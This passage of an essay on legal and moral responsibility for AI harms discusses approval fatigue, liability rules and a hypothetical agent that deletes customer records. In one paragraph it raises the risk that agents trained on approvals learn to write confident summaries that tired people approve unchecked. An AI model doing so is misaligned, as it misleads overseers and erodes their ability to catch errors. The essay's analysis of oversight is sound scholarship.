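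They prefer involved interaction for safety, but argue that it has an unavoidable trade-off. Each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which divides one large black box into several smaller ones. But each answer also influences later steps, making it harder to tell whose decision caused any harm. With a single approval at the end, it is clear what the person decided, but not how the machine arrived at its proposal.

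Chiodo and colleagues argue for this trade-off informally but do not prove it, and "unavoidable" seems too strong. With good records, an investigator could run the system again with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the harm still occurred. She would have to guess how the person would have answered the later questions, so attribution would be difficult but not hopeless. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes records that would let investigators trace a bad outcome through the actions of several AI agents.

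*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under formally specified conditions. Even then, a court could still order compensation under strict liability, which doesn't depend on finding who was at fault.

Attribution under trivial monitoring is also of limited use. The log proves that the controller did not press the button, but not that she should have, and a clear record of her inaction makes her easy to blame. Chiodo and colleagues warn against such scapegoating, and would hold the person fully liable only if she was malicious or seriously negligent. However, they overstate their main example when they write that the law did not hold Uber accountable in any way. Uber did settle with Elaine Herzberg's family.

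One proposal for harm whose causes are hard to separate is to learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers had inhaled asbestos at several workplaces and developed a deadly cancer, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Courts could similarly divide the cost of an AI accident by how much each party had added to the risk. But if one party has no money, the victim loses that part of the compensation, which is why Parliament soon reversed the rule for that cancer.

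### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or making payments, and may ask its user to approve some of them. If the user can only approve a step or stop the agent, her role is repeated trivial monitoring, even though the number of questions she answers can make it look like involved interaction.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why such approval gets worse with use. The user wants the task finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans and reports faster than she can read them. After enough harmless requests, she develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying close attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.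 The user also gets less practice at the work itself, so she becomes worse at judging it.

Developers could accidentally make this worse if they treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, because the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed. Their paper is an argument with no new experiment, and some of its evidence is programmers' accounts of their own boredom. One could object that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent takes actions, whereas a search engine only returns results for the user to judge.

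Suppose an agent asks an office worker for 200 approvals a day. Spending two minutes on each would take her six hours and 40 minutes, most of her working day. At five seconds each, she would finish in about 17 minutes but read almost nothing. An employer who expects the agent to save time is therefore counting on her not to read most of the requests. Matthias made a similar point about software that diagnoses cancer where no specialist is available. He argued that nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert to check it.

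One day she tells the agent to free up storage space, and it asks permission to delete 40 folders. She approves, but one of them holds the only copy of the customer records. Unlike the robot controller, she had the relevant information in front of her, so it is fair to ask her why she approved the deletion.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) would hold her responsible only if she had the authority to stop the agent, access to the relevant information, the tools to change the outcome and enough time, which she lacked. In terms of meaningful human control, the agent tracked her immediate instruction but not her wider purpose of keeping the business running. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can follow an instruction perfectly and still fail to serve the purpose behind it. The paper puts less weight on finding somebody to blame than on building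 agents whose risks are acceptable from the start.

Green's approach would require her employer to test beforehand whether people notice a dangerous request among 200 routine ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known errors, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Crootof and colleagues would ask whether she was supposed to catch mistakes or merely authorise the work. Tschider and Htin would look at the developer, who could have made deletions reversible, and at the employer, who could have denied the agent access to the customer records.

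Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents act alone within set limits and saving the person's attention for decisions that need it. If only ten of the 200 daily requests involve irreversible actions, she can review those in 20 minutes, at two minutes each. If she then approves a deletion without reading it, it is fair to hold her partly responsible.

### Where the positions really part

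These positions are largely compatible. The same law could require a named person to explain what happened, require her employer to test the oversight and define her role, and still make the developer pay damages. Where the positions conflict, it is mainly because their holders assume different facts.

Scholars disagree about whether people can supervise AI systems. Green and Tschider are right to doubt the general assumption that they can, but the doubt applies more to some tasks than to others. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it, but a driver can't respond to a warning that comes half a second before her car leaves the lane. Ability can also change within a day, since an office worker who reads her first ten requests properly may not be reading the 150th. The case for holding a particular person responsible therefore depends on evidence about whether people can supervise that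 task under those conditions.

They also disagree about whether liability changes behaviour. If it doesn't, the argument that responsibility motivates care fails, although victims would still deserve an explanation. Among individuals, heavier penalties have not clearly reduced the number of fake citations, and keeping a record seems to have made the radiologists in Bernstein's study defer more to wrong AI results. Liability should influence companies more, because they can respond by changing a design or hiring staff. Uber put a second operator back in its test cars after the Tempe crash, but a death and months of bad publicity could explain that just as well as fear of lawsuits.

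The remaining disagreement is about who can prevent harm most cheaply. Htin relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin expects this to be the developer, because one improvement to a system protects all its users. Suppose making an agent's deletions reversible costs its developer $500,000, while checking every deletion costs each of 1,000 offices $5,000 a year. Together, the offices would spend $5 million a year on a problem the developer could fix once for a tenth of that.

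But the developer doesn't know that one office must keep certain files for ten years, and the office can protect them with a rule that takes an hour to write. If the user typed the wrong folder name, she may be the only person who could have noticed. Which party can most easily prevent a failure thus depends on the kind of failure, which is a reason to distrust any rule that always makes the same party pay. In the control room, the developer could have tested its robots on people who were kneeling, and the employer could have paid for a video feed. The controller's only available precaution was to stop all twenty robots and leave them there.
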